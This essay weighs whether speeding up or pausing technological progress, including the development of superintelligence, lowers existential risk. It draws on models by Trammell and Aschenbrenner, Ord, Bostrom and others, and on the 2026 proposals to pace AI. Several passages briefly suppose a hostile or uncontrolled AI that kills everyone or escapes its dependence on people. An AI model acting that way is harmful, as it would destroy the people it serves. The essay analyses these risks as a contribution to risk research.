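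The leap is an enormous change, but it improves the chance of survival only slightly. After its peak, the hazard declines by only about 0.4% a year in the long run, so roughly nine-tenths of the remaining risk lies beyond the peak. The leap brings all of that risk forward without removing it. Cutting the hazard by a tenth at every future date would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 68%, four times the gain from the leap. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety and leaving growth as it is.

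The same commenter doubts that speed helps when the world is at low risk now and a very high peak in risk lies ahead. If the hazard depends only on technology and the world will cross the peak anyway, a higher peak strengthens the case for crossing it quickly. The doubt is reasonable if people could stop before the peak or find a safer way across it, or if crossing quickly would make the peak higher.

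The government in the model also looks ahead. If people expect faster growth, the future they stand to lose is more valuable, so they spend more on protecting it before the growth arrives. Both effects strengthen the case for faster growth, provided governments behave as the model assumes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the trade-off, in which faster growth may make each year more dangerous, but we could face "fewer years of risk overall" because we would sooner be rich enough to put safety first.

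### When progress itself is the danger

All of this concerns the danger of having a technology, but developing it may be dangerous too. The slides give the examples of work in a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. For these cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to *s*^ζ, where *s* is the speed of progress. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how sharply the danger per year rises when progress speeds up.

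The world still spends 1/*s* years on each unit of technology, so the risk per unit is proportional to *s*^ζ/*s*, or *s*^(ζ−1). Suppose developing a set of technologies at normal speed adds 0.10 to cumulative risk. The table shows the effect of doubling that speed.

| ζ | Yearly hazard | Time taken | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Half | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Half | 0.07 |
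| 1 | Twice as high | Half | 0.10 |
| 2 | Four times as high | Half | 0.20 |

When ζ is 0, speed has no effect on the yearly hazard, and the risk is a state risk. Going faster lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

When ζ is 1, each experiment is equally dangerous however many others are going on. The economist Charles Jones assumed this in a 2016 model he called "Russian roulette", in which every advance is another pull of the trigger, and in a later model of AI.

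ζ might be above 1 if rapid progress left less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, or if inspectors could not keep up. Competition could have a similar effect. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more competing firms, more of them go into speed, and the risk that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe rises. On the other hand, ζ might be below 1 if several experiments run at once could share the same protection.

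Government policy can raise the threshold. Once the government in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5.

They warn against relying on this. Their formula is based on the assumption that the same safety spending protects against every experiment under way. That is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories might have a leak, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They therefore conclude only that acceleration could either raise or lower transition risk, and that policy can affect which it does.

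### Slowing down and stopping

Suppose progress requires ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all ten is about 90% whether people do one a year or one a decade, so slowing down doesn't reduce the total risk. Stopping after four would raise the chance of survival to 96%.

In Jones's model it can therefore be best to stop, even though the speed before that point makes no difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive the stopping point when γ is above 1:

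*A* = ((δ̄ + γ − 1)/δ̄)^(1/(γ−1)).

At a consumption of 1, life is only just worth living, and δ̄ now sets the risk of each proportional advance in technology. If γ is 2 and δ̄ is 0.01, so that doubling the level of technology carries a risk of about 0.7%, people should stop advancing technology when their consumption reaches 101 times that level. If δ̄ is 0.1, they should stop at 11 times.

A pause only slows the experiments down unless it becomes permanent. If people put off the fifth experiment for 20 years and then do all six that remain, they will still have faced the same ten dangers. The pause helps only if they use it to make the remaining experiments safer or to learn which ones to abandon.

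Stopping is also risky if the world is already in a dangerous state. The six abandoned experiments would have added about 0.06 to cumulative risk. A state risk of 0.1% a year adds about that much in 60 years and then keeps accruing. If the tenth experiment would have ended the state risk, people who stop at the fourth will be worse off after those 60 years. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* says more generally that standing still has its own risks, though they are not always greater than the risks of progress.

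Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised their paper in December 2025 to combine both kinds of risk. The abstract of the revision, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), states that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". That rate need not be higher than today's. The table gives the cumulative risk for two sizes of transition risk, assuming that safety is 100 years away at the present speed, the state risk is 0.1% a year, and ζ is 2.

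| Speed | Transition risk of 0.025% a year at present speed | Transition risk of 0.4% a year at present speed |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the present speed | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Present speed | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Double | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Four times | 0.125 | 1.63 |

The world should double its speed under the smaller transition risk and halve it under the larger one, but it should not stop in either case.

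Readers can easily miss this. For example, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the revised paper's statement that merely bringing experiments forward leaves cumulative risk unchanged, but its advice to executives is that risk is "outrun" rather than eliminated by waiting. This is true of a state risk that can be escaped, but not of a risk created by the activity being sped up.

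### Technologies that advance separately

The result for state risk depends on every technology speeding up together. Suppose people will learn to make a dangerous germ in 2040 and a vaccine that defeats it in 2050. If both arrive ten years earlier, the world is still exposed for ten years. If only the germ arrives ten years earlier, the world is exposed for 20.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme case, in which the hazard is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor. That factor falls as (1 + *t*)^−2, where *t* is the time in years, regardless of how technology develops. If dangerous technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the hazard falls as (1 + *t*)^−1.5 and cumulative risk is finite. If it grows faster, as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the hazard falls only as (1 + *t*)^−0.5, cumulative risk becomes infinite, and the chance of lasting survival drops to zero.

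This limits what we can infer about AI from the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse balanced acceleration, not a programme that brings forward one powerful technology, and they say their results do not apply to subsidies for risky technologies that nobody would otherwise have invented. This also suggests that effort would be better spent speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones.

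Markets tend to do the reverse. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, argues that firms have stronger incentives to build dangerous capability than defensive capacity. A firm keeps much of the profit from a more powerful system, while the benefits of a safer one go largely to its rivals and to people not yet born. The lecture concludes that we should be more concerned with the composition and governance of growth than with whether growth in general is good or bad for survival.

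### Whether governments would pay for safety

The falling half of the Kuznets curve requires governments to spend more on safety as people get richer, but governments have reasons not to. Safety from extinction benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. Thorstad adds that short election cycles discourage politicians from spending on the distant future. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft, points out that a country afraid of being conquered may spend on dangerous weapons however rich it is.

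Trammell and Aschenbrenner's appendix contains evidence that present policy is far from ideal. They cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over ten years would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. By their calculation, the spending is less than a thousandth of the world's consumption over the decade and would remove about a twentieth of the risk. A government that balanced consumption against safety as the model requires would already have paid for such a cheap reduction in risk.

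Slower growth is not necessarily safer when policy is poor. The simplest version of the model has no government, and passing through dangerous levels faster still lowers the cumulative risk if that risk is finite. But without good policy, we lose the main reason to expect it to be finite.

### Thorstad's doubt that risk will ever fall

The idea that we live in an unusually dangerous period that will soon end is often called the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad thinks it is probably false. People who believe that risk is high now usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, so he asks why the risk should fall instead of rising.

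Thorstad finds the suggestion that humanity will grow wiser too vague, and tries to measure one part of it. If the world's countries united, they would take account of harm to everyone, not only to their own citizens. A country with 5% of the world's people would then care about 20 times as many people as before. For China and India, which have more than 15% each, the increase would be less than sevenfold. He thinks a safe future needs a much larger change.

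Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which account for very little of the risk by Ord's estimates. Thorstad doubts that it would soon protect them against a hostile AI or an engineered germ, since either could reach the colonies too.

He considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a safer future, but the version he criticises was an early draft in which consumption caused the danger. He objects that the worst risks come from technology, and that safety research can also be dangerous. For example, Ord and others doubt that we should develop a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth, because it could also push them towards it.

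The 2024 version partly answers Thorstad. Its hazard rises directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe this version withstands his criticism. However, they still assume that β is greater than α, so the hazard would fall if people kept their consumption constant and put all further growth into safety. That is close to what Thorstad disputes. If β were no greater than α, the hazard could fall to zero only if consumption did too, which would destroy civilisation in another way.

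Even a temporary period of danger may last too long to survive. At a risk of 20% a century, the chance of surviving two dangerous centuries is 64%. For ten centuries it is 11%, and for 50 it is about 1 in 70,000.

If Thorstad is right, the risk is permanent and the chance of lasting survival is zero at any speed. Someone who cares only about lasting survival, and gives Thorstad a 90% chance of being right, should therefore still consider the 10% chance that Thorstad is wrong. On the simulation's figures, the expected gain from a ten-year leap would fall from 0.7 percentage points to 0.07.

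But most people also care how long a doomed civilisation lasts, and faster technological progress can shorten that time. Suppose the risk of civilisation ending is 0.1% a year now and will rise permanently to 1% a year once a new technology arrives. If the technology arrives in 50 years, civilisation lasts about 144 more years on average; if it arrives in ten, about 109. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can have this effect.

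### Five risks to classify

Asteroid impacts are a state risk that people could escape by learning to deflect asteroids safely. The reason to hurry is small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for all natural extinction risks together, so a ten-year delay adds at most about a 1 in 87,000 chance of extinction.

*Nuclear war* is also a state risk while large arsenals exist. This is a reason to hurry towards disarmament, or anything else that would make such a war less likely or less deadly, but not to hurry with technologies that leave the arsenals as they are.

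*Engineered germs* pose both kinds of risk. Creating mirror bacteria for the first time would be a step that people could decline to take. Once the ability to make deadly germs is widespread, the risk becomes a state risk, which grows with every year of exposure. The advice then changes from avoiding the step to building defences as fast as possible.

*The first superintelligence* is mainly a transition risk. Its date does not affect the chance of survival if the risk would be the same in any year. Delay helps only if people use the time to prepare in ways that reduce the risk. An AI that nobody fully controlled but that had not yet caused a disaster would also create a state risk for as long as it ran.

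*Natural vacuum decay* is a permanent risk, as far as anyone knows. Progress cannot prevent it, and it would destroy machines on or near Earth, so doing anything sooner would not improve the chances of surviving it.

Misclassifying a risk can reverse the advice. Suppose the first superintelligence carries a 5% risk if people build it now, and each year of preparation would lower that by 0.2 percentage points. Waiting ten years would then reduce the risk to 3%. But someone who reads a forecast of "5% over the next decade" might spread it evenly and treat it as a state risk of about 0.5% a year that ends once superintelligence exists. They would conclude that ten years of delay would add a risk of about 5%, and that people should build it at once. Spreading Ord's 1 in 6 over a century, to get a hazard of 0.18% a year, can lead to the same mistake, because much of his figure comes from AI and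 other new technologies.

The opposite mistake is to treat a state risk as a step we have already passed. Civilisation has survived alongside nuclear weapons since 1945, but that does not mean the world can take its time over disarmament. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting another 30 years would add about a 3% chance of catastrophe, however many years have passed without one.

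## Working out whether hurrying helps

While a state risk persists, every year of waiting adds risk, and we can estimate how much. In the estimate, we have to allow for catastrophes that would destroy the machines too, and for any danger that haste adds. The numbers below illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

### One calculation for both replies

Let λ (lambda) be the yearly chance of an event that ends biological sentience on Earth. Let *c* be the share of those events that would also end self-sufficient machines, and let Δ (delta) be the number of years by which hurrying brings self-sufficiency forward. During those years, such an event would leave nothing if the machines were not ready. If they were ready, some would survive in a share 1 − *c* of cases. Assuming the machines are sentient, hurrying raises the chance that sentience survives by a proportion of about

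(1 − *c*)λΔ.

Suppose λ is 0.1%, *c* is 0.5, and machines would become self-sufficient in 30 years if nobody hurried. The chance that sentience lasts those 30 years is *e*^(−0.03), or 97.0%. If the machines are ready in 20 years instead, the risk halves for the last ten years, and the chance rises to *e*^(−0.025), or 97.5%. This matches the 0.5% relative improvement given by the formula. The improvement is the same for every later date, because the risks after year 30 are the same either way.

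If every catastrophe would also destroy the machines, *c* is 1 and the gain from hurrying is zero. This is the strongest form of the common-cause reply. The timing reply concerns a one-off risk, which is not part of λ. If creating the machines carries a 5% risk on either date, both chances are multiplied by 0.95 and their ratio stays the same.

Bringing self-sufficiency forward from 2056 to 2046 helps only if the catastrophe happens between those dates. A catastrophe in 2030 would come too early either way. So λ should be the hazard in that decade, from 2046 to 2056, which could be higher or lower than today's.

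A λ of 0.1% a year is generous, since it is more than half of the 0.18% a year that Ord's estimate implies for the destruction of humanity, and most disasters that could kill every person would spare some animals. Much of Ord's figure also comes from AI. That risk is no reason to build AI sooner, so it should be counted as transition risk, not in λ.

Someone who wants to save civilisation can use the chance of human extinction for λ instead. They can also use a lower *c*, because a pandemic would spare the machines. With λ still at 0.1% and *c* at 0.2, ten years would be worth 0.8%.

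### The limit on natural risk

If we count only natural dangers, λ is far smaller. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimate an upper limit on this natural rate from how long humans have already survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate were a constant 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower.

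A less strict test rules out any rate that would have given us less than a one in ten chance of lasting this long. That lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying the same test to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

A long record of survival may only show that we were lucky, since we could not ask the question if our ancestors had died out. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested this objection by supposing that a species must develop something like language or science before it can study its own history. If species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that reached that stage in time would have done so unusually fast, and they would look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than our 200,000. In their simplest model, allowing for this kind of luck changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

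The objection succeeds only if species take a nearly fixed time, about 200,000 years, to become scientific. Every species that asked the question would then find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous its past. The paper argues that this is implausible because chance plays a part in almost every biological and cultural process.

The limit covers human extinction, and the end of all biological sentience must be rarer. If *c* is zero, reaching self-sufficiency ten years earlier therefore improves the chance of survival by at most about 0.001%, or 0.07% using the limit of 1 in 14,000.

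So any substantial gain must come from protection against man-made dangers, since past survival puts no such limit on their likelihood. But progress may also affect when those dangers arrive. If general progress brings forward a dangerous new germ by as many years as it brings forward the machines, the world is exposed to the germ without a backup for just as long, and the gain disappears. The formula gives the full benefit only if the danger's date stays the same.

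### How little extra danger cancels the gain

Hurrying may also make the transition more dangerous. In the table, creating self-sufficient machines on the slower schedule carries an assumed 5% risk of ending all sentience. The table shows how far that risk could rise before it cancelled the benefit of finishing ten years sooner.

| | With man-made dangers | Natural dangers only |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, λ | 0.1% | 1 in 870,000 |
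| Share that also ends the machines, *c* | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gain from ten years | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Highest transition risk that still breaks even | 5.47% | 5.001% |

Nobody can estimate the transition risk of advanced AI to within half a percentage point, let alone a thousandth of one. If each year of preparation would lower that risk by 0.2 percentage points, losing ten years would raise it by two points, about four times the increase that the gain in the first column could offset.

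The transition risk must also measure the same loss as λ. Suppose a hostile AI kills everyone but carries on as a sentient successor. Someone who only wants sentience to continue wouldn't see this as a loss, so it wouldn't count as transition risk, but for someone who thinks the successor's aims matter, it may be one of the worst possible outcomes. A war that leaves neither people nor working machines counts against hurrying on either view.

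If a surviving machine world would be worth only a quarter as much as a future with living people, raising the chance of survival by 0.5 percentage points is worth about 0.125% of that better future. An even smaller drawback would then be enough to cancel the benefit of hurrying.

### Making the right thing come sooner

Δ measures how much sooner machines can look after themselves, not how much sooner AI becomes capable. Suppose that by default capable AI arrives in 15 years and self-sufficiency in 25. A rush brings capable AI forward by ten years but self-sufficiency by only two, because robots, mines and chip factories take longer to build. With λ at 0.1% and *c* at 0.5, the gain is 0.1%, whereas using ten years for Δ would give 0.5%.

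Rushing could make things worse. Suppose capable AI doubles the hazard to 0.2% a year by making biological weapons easier to design. Without the rush, the world spends 15 years at 0.1% and ten at 0.2%, for a cumulative risk of 3.5% by year 25. With the rush, it spends five years at 0.1% and 20 at 0.2%, though the machines would survive half the catastrophes in the last two years. The chance of losing everything by year 25 rises to 4.3%, even though the backup arrives earlier.

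Speeding up robots and factories instead would avoid this longer gap, but it would also bring forward the day when a hostile AI could kill everyone without destroying itself.

### When progress also brings the end closer

People have reasons to hurry besides having a backup. Science and technology have helped make lives longer, freer and richer, so getting more of their benefits sooner seems good. In his 2024 Forethought paper, Ord argues that whether it is good depends on how humanity ends.

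Imagine that humanity has three years left, worth 1, 2 and 3 units of value, for a total of 6. Then suppose a burst of progress puts everything a year ahead.

| | Yearly values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 1, 2, 3 | 6 |
| Burst, with the end fixed by an outside clock | 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| Burst, with the end coming a year sooner | 2, 3 | 5 |

If an outside cause, such as an asteroid already on its way, fixes the date of humanity's end, hurrying means people skip a year worth 1 and gain a year worth 4. If progress brings the end forward, perhaps through an invention that soon kills everyone, they skip the same year and gain nothing. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

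Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the general result. Let *v*₀ be the value of a year now, *v*_τ the value of a year at the end, and δ*t* the number of years by which progress jumps ahead. The approximate change in total value is

- (*v*_τ − *v*₀)δ*t* if the end date is fixed from outside
- −*v*₀δ*t* if the end comes sooner too.

Neither expression contains the length of the future. Whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, being a year ahead either swaps a year at the start for one at the end or just loses the year at the start. Jumping ahead a whole year would also be very hard. Ord suggests it might take something like everyone alive working for a year, so realistic projects might gain days.

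A permanent increase in the speed of progress has a larger effect. Suppose a future would last 1,010 years with an average value of 2 units a year, but everything happens 1% faster. If the end also comes sooner, the future lasts 1,000 years and loses 20 units. If the end date is fixed and years at the end are worth 3 units each, the ten years left over add 30 units, for a net gain of 10.

Ord doubts that many changes of this kind are permanent, because somebody else would often have made them later. Agriculture, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world. An inventor who builds the first self-sufficient robot economy may likewise only make it happen sooner.

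### Replies to Ord

We don't know which kind of ending to expect, so one reply is to weigh both. If the chance of an outside ending is *p*, getting ahead is worthwhile on average when *p* × *v*_τ is greater than *v*₀. In the three-year example, the extra year is worth 4 and the skipped year is worth 1, so getting ahead breaks even at a 25% chance of an outside ending. If life at the end were 100 times as good as now, it would break even at a 1% chance.

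*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* makes a related argument. A civilisation that lasts until an outside event ends it has probably spread widely, governed itself well and avoided destroying itself, so it has probably created far more value than one destroyed by its own technology. The essay concludes that even if both endings are equally likely, we should act mainly for the sake of the world where the ending comes from outside, and so speed progress up. It acknowledges that the conclusion could reverse if, for example, self-inflicted endings were 15 times as likely and worlds ended by outside events were only ten times as valuable.

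But whether getting ahead helps depends on the value of a year at the end, not on the total value of each world. Suppose a civilisation stays at today's level for a billion years until its star dies. Its total value is enormous, yet it gains nothing by getting a year ahead, because the year it adds is worth the same as the year it skips. If self-inflicted endings are 15 times as likely as external ones, getting ahead helps only when a final year is worth more than 16 present ones. The essay's reasons for thinking that long-lived civilisations do well still support hurrying, but only as reasons to expect better final years.

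A stronger reply is that progress might change whether the catastrophe happens, as well as when. Ord accepts that hurrying can do more good than harm if getting a year ahead means skipping that year's risk. Suppose the future is worth as much as 10,000 years like the present one, and the yearly risk is 0.1%. Skipping a year of risk then saves ten years' worth of value on average and loses only the one year skipped.

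Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this effect to argue that faster progress can lower cumulative state risk. They leave out the chance that new technology will protect people from natural disasters, and note that including it would strengthen their case. But faster progress does not remove the danger of a step people will still take.

Economists often give future benefits less weight simply because they come later. If each year counts half as much as the one before, a future with yearly values of 1, 2 and 3 is worth 2.75 today, while a shorter one with values of 2 and 3 is worth 3.5. An impatient society would choose the shorter future. Ord thinks this would be a troubling reason to support progress, since it depends on not caring much about the people alive when the end comes.

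MacAskill questions Ord's assumption that value flows steadily over time. A civilisation might gather a fixed stock of resources and use it up slowly or quickly. Living faster would then shorten its future but would be neither good nor bad in itself, just as a household gets the same number of meals from its stores however quickly it eats them.

Ord's result also assumes that present years are good. If the suffering in factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, skipping a year at the present level would be a benefit. His argument doesn't imply that progress should stop, because he compares the same path at two different dates, and a world that never advanced would be on a different path.

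### Delay and the size of the future

The stock of resources may be shrinking while we wait. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) points out that stars are burning fuel that a more advanced civilisation could use. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, each able to support about 10¹⁰ people. On those figures, we would lose more than 10¹³ possible lives for every second we delay settling it.

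Despite this seemingly overwhelming case for hurrying, Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts all possible future lives equally should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do might change the date of settlement by years or decades. He calculates that, for such a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

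At the same exchange rate of 10 million years to one percentage point, hurrying by ten years is worth a millionth of a point. Even protection against natural disasters alone, at up to 0.001 percentage points, could be worth about a thousand times as much. An impersonal case for hurrying therefore has to rest mainly on survival, because reaching the stars earlier matters far less than a small change in the chance of reaching them at all.

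Bostrom noted that the answer changes for someone who cares only about actual people, not possible ones. For that person, human extinction would be terrible but comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease, because it would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each life. If advanced technology might also let people now alive live vastly longer, they have a reason to want it before they die, so someone with this view has to balance speed against safety.

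### The interests of people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs the years of life people could gain from superintelligence against the risk that it kills everyone. In its simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise that average to 1,400. The only choice is between launching it at once and never launching it. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. The highest acceptable risk is therefore about 97%.

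This limit depends heavily on how long the later lives are. If success extended life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The limit also depends on how much people value distant years. If they discount the future by 3% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a limit of 44% even with the 1,400-year lives.

In practice, people can delay launching AI while researchers make it safer. In the next model, the risk at launch falls by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the benefit of another year of safety work no longer exceeds the harm from another year of deaths.

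The same method works for someone who wants sentience to survive and counts superintelligence as the backup. Their loss from a year of waiting is (1 − *c*)λ. The table assumes that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, with no discounting. The last two rows also assume that a successful launch makes machines self-sufficient at once.

| What the decision-maker counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Time to wait |
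|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | 2.4% | 19% | 8 months |
| Survival of sentience, with λ at 0.1% and *c* at 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 36 years |
| Survival of sentience, natural dangers only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 93 years |

All three rows use the same forecast about AI. The first wait is much shorter because that person wants to save people now alive. The second and third differ because they assume different chances of a catastrophe that the machines would survive. The long waits are less certain because they depend on the risk falling by a tenth a year for decades, but Bostrom expects safety work to slow down once researchers have solved the easier problems.

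He also thinks that when developers pause matters more than how long they pause. Until a full superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. He expects a burst of progress in the first weeks or months, then slower gains. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully.

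With good tests, the best launch date may depend on the results. In one version of the model, developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when a test fails.

A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, but someone who is 85 or seriously ill probably cannot. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier date, because they have less to lose and are less able to wait.

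A commenter in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complains that the paper should put its most important assumptions first and show how much the results depend on them. The commenter thinks readers will take the paper's memorable lines as general advice, when they hold only for someone who shares those assumptions. The 36-year wait in the table supports this complaint.

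Häggström objects more strongly in *Full speed ahead!*. He admires Bostrom's earlier work on protecting future generations and is dismayed that Bostrom now leaves them out. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving them for later work, but Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom publish a reckless recommendation and then disown it as merely the result of one viewpoint.

Häggström also argues that the calculation is wrong about what living people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for caution by counting each extra year of life as worth less than the one before. But for the simple choice between launching at once and never launching, his middle setting lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. If Häggström is right, that adjustment is much too small.

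Many people also care about their descendants. Bostrom argues that concern for others roughly cancels out, because the old care about the young and the young care about the old. Häggström replies that this covers only people already alive. A grandmother who hopes her family will continue for centuries has a present preference that the model leaves out.

Finally, Häggström objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. A defender of Bostrom could answer that nobody has asked the sick and old to consent to a delay either, and that 170,000 people die every day. That is a reason to ask the sick and old too, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide for everyone.

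### Choosing what to speed up

We could speed up some kinds of progress relative to others, which Ord calls differential progress. He points out that if advancing everything would be harmful but advancing certain parts would be good, then advancing the rest must be even more harmful than advancing everything, which is awkward for people who favour progress in general. He suggests we might need faster moral and institutional progress, and perhaps slower technological and economic progress.

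Someone who wants sentience to survive could get the same benefit as a ten-year rush by making a catastrophe less likely. In the example where machines become self-sufficient in 30 years, λ is 0.1% and *c* is 0.5, the rush was worth 0.5%. Cutting λ by a sixth over those 30 years would be worth the same, and would also save the people and animals that a backup would leave to die. Better detection of new germs or an agreement never to create mirror bacteria might achieve this.

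People could also make the machines sturdier. Suppose that spreading factories more widely lowered *c* from 0.5 to 0.4 once the machines were self-sufficient. The yearly risk would fall by 0.01 percentage points, which would add up to the same 0.5% after 50 years. This benefit would keep growing after that, while the benefit of the rush would stay at 0.5%.

It is hard to know in advance which technologies will protect us. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* gives the example of early nuclear physicists, who might have guessed that their work would lead to large explosives but not to weapons that could destroy cities. Similarly, a robot that can repair a power station in an emergency can also make a hostile AI less dependent on people. Differential progress works best where the effects are fairly predictable, as with a vaccine or a sensor that detects disease.

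### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

Häggström also criticises Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for insisting on pushing forward with AI despite its dangers. Later in 2026 Amodei called for slower development. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

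These proposals assume that haste adds risk and that people would use the extra time to make the next model safer. A small improvement in safety would justify the wait. With λ at 0.1% and *c* at 0.5, delaying self-sufficiency by 90 days lowers the chance that sentience survives by about 0.012%, or 1 part in 8,000. The delay would be worthwhile if testing during those 90 days lowered the transition risk by more than about 0.012 percentage points.

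How people carry out a pause also matters. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might move to secret projects or less careful countries, or computing power might build up during the pause and allow a sudden leap afterwards. Bostrom sees fewer of these dangers when a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any such lead is now only a few months.
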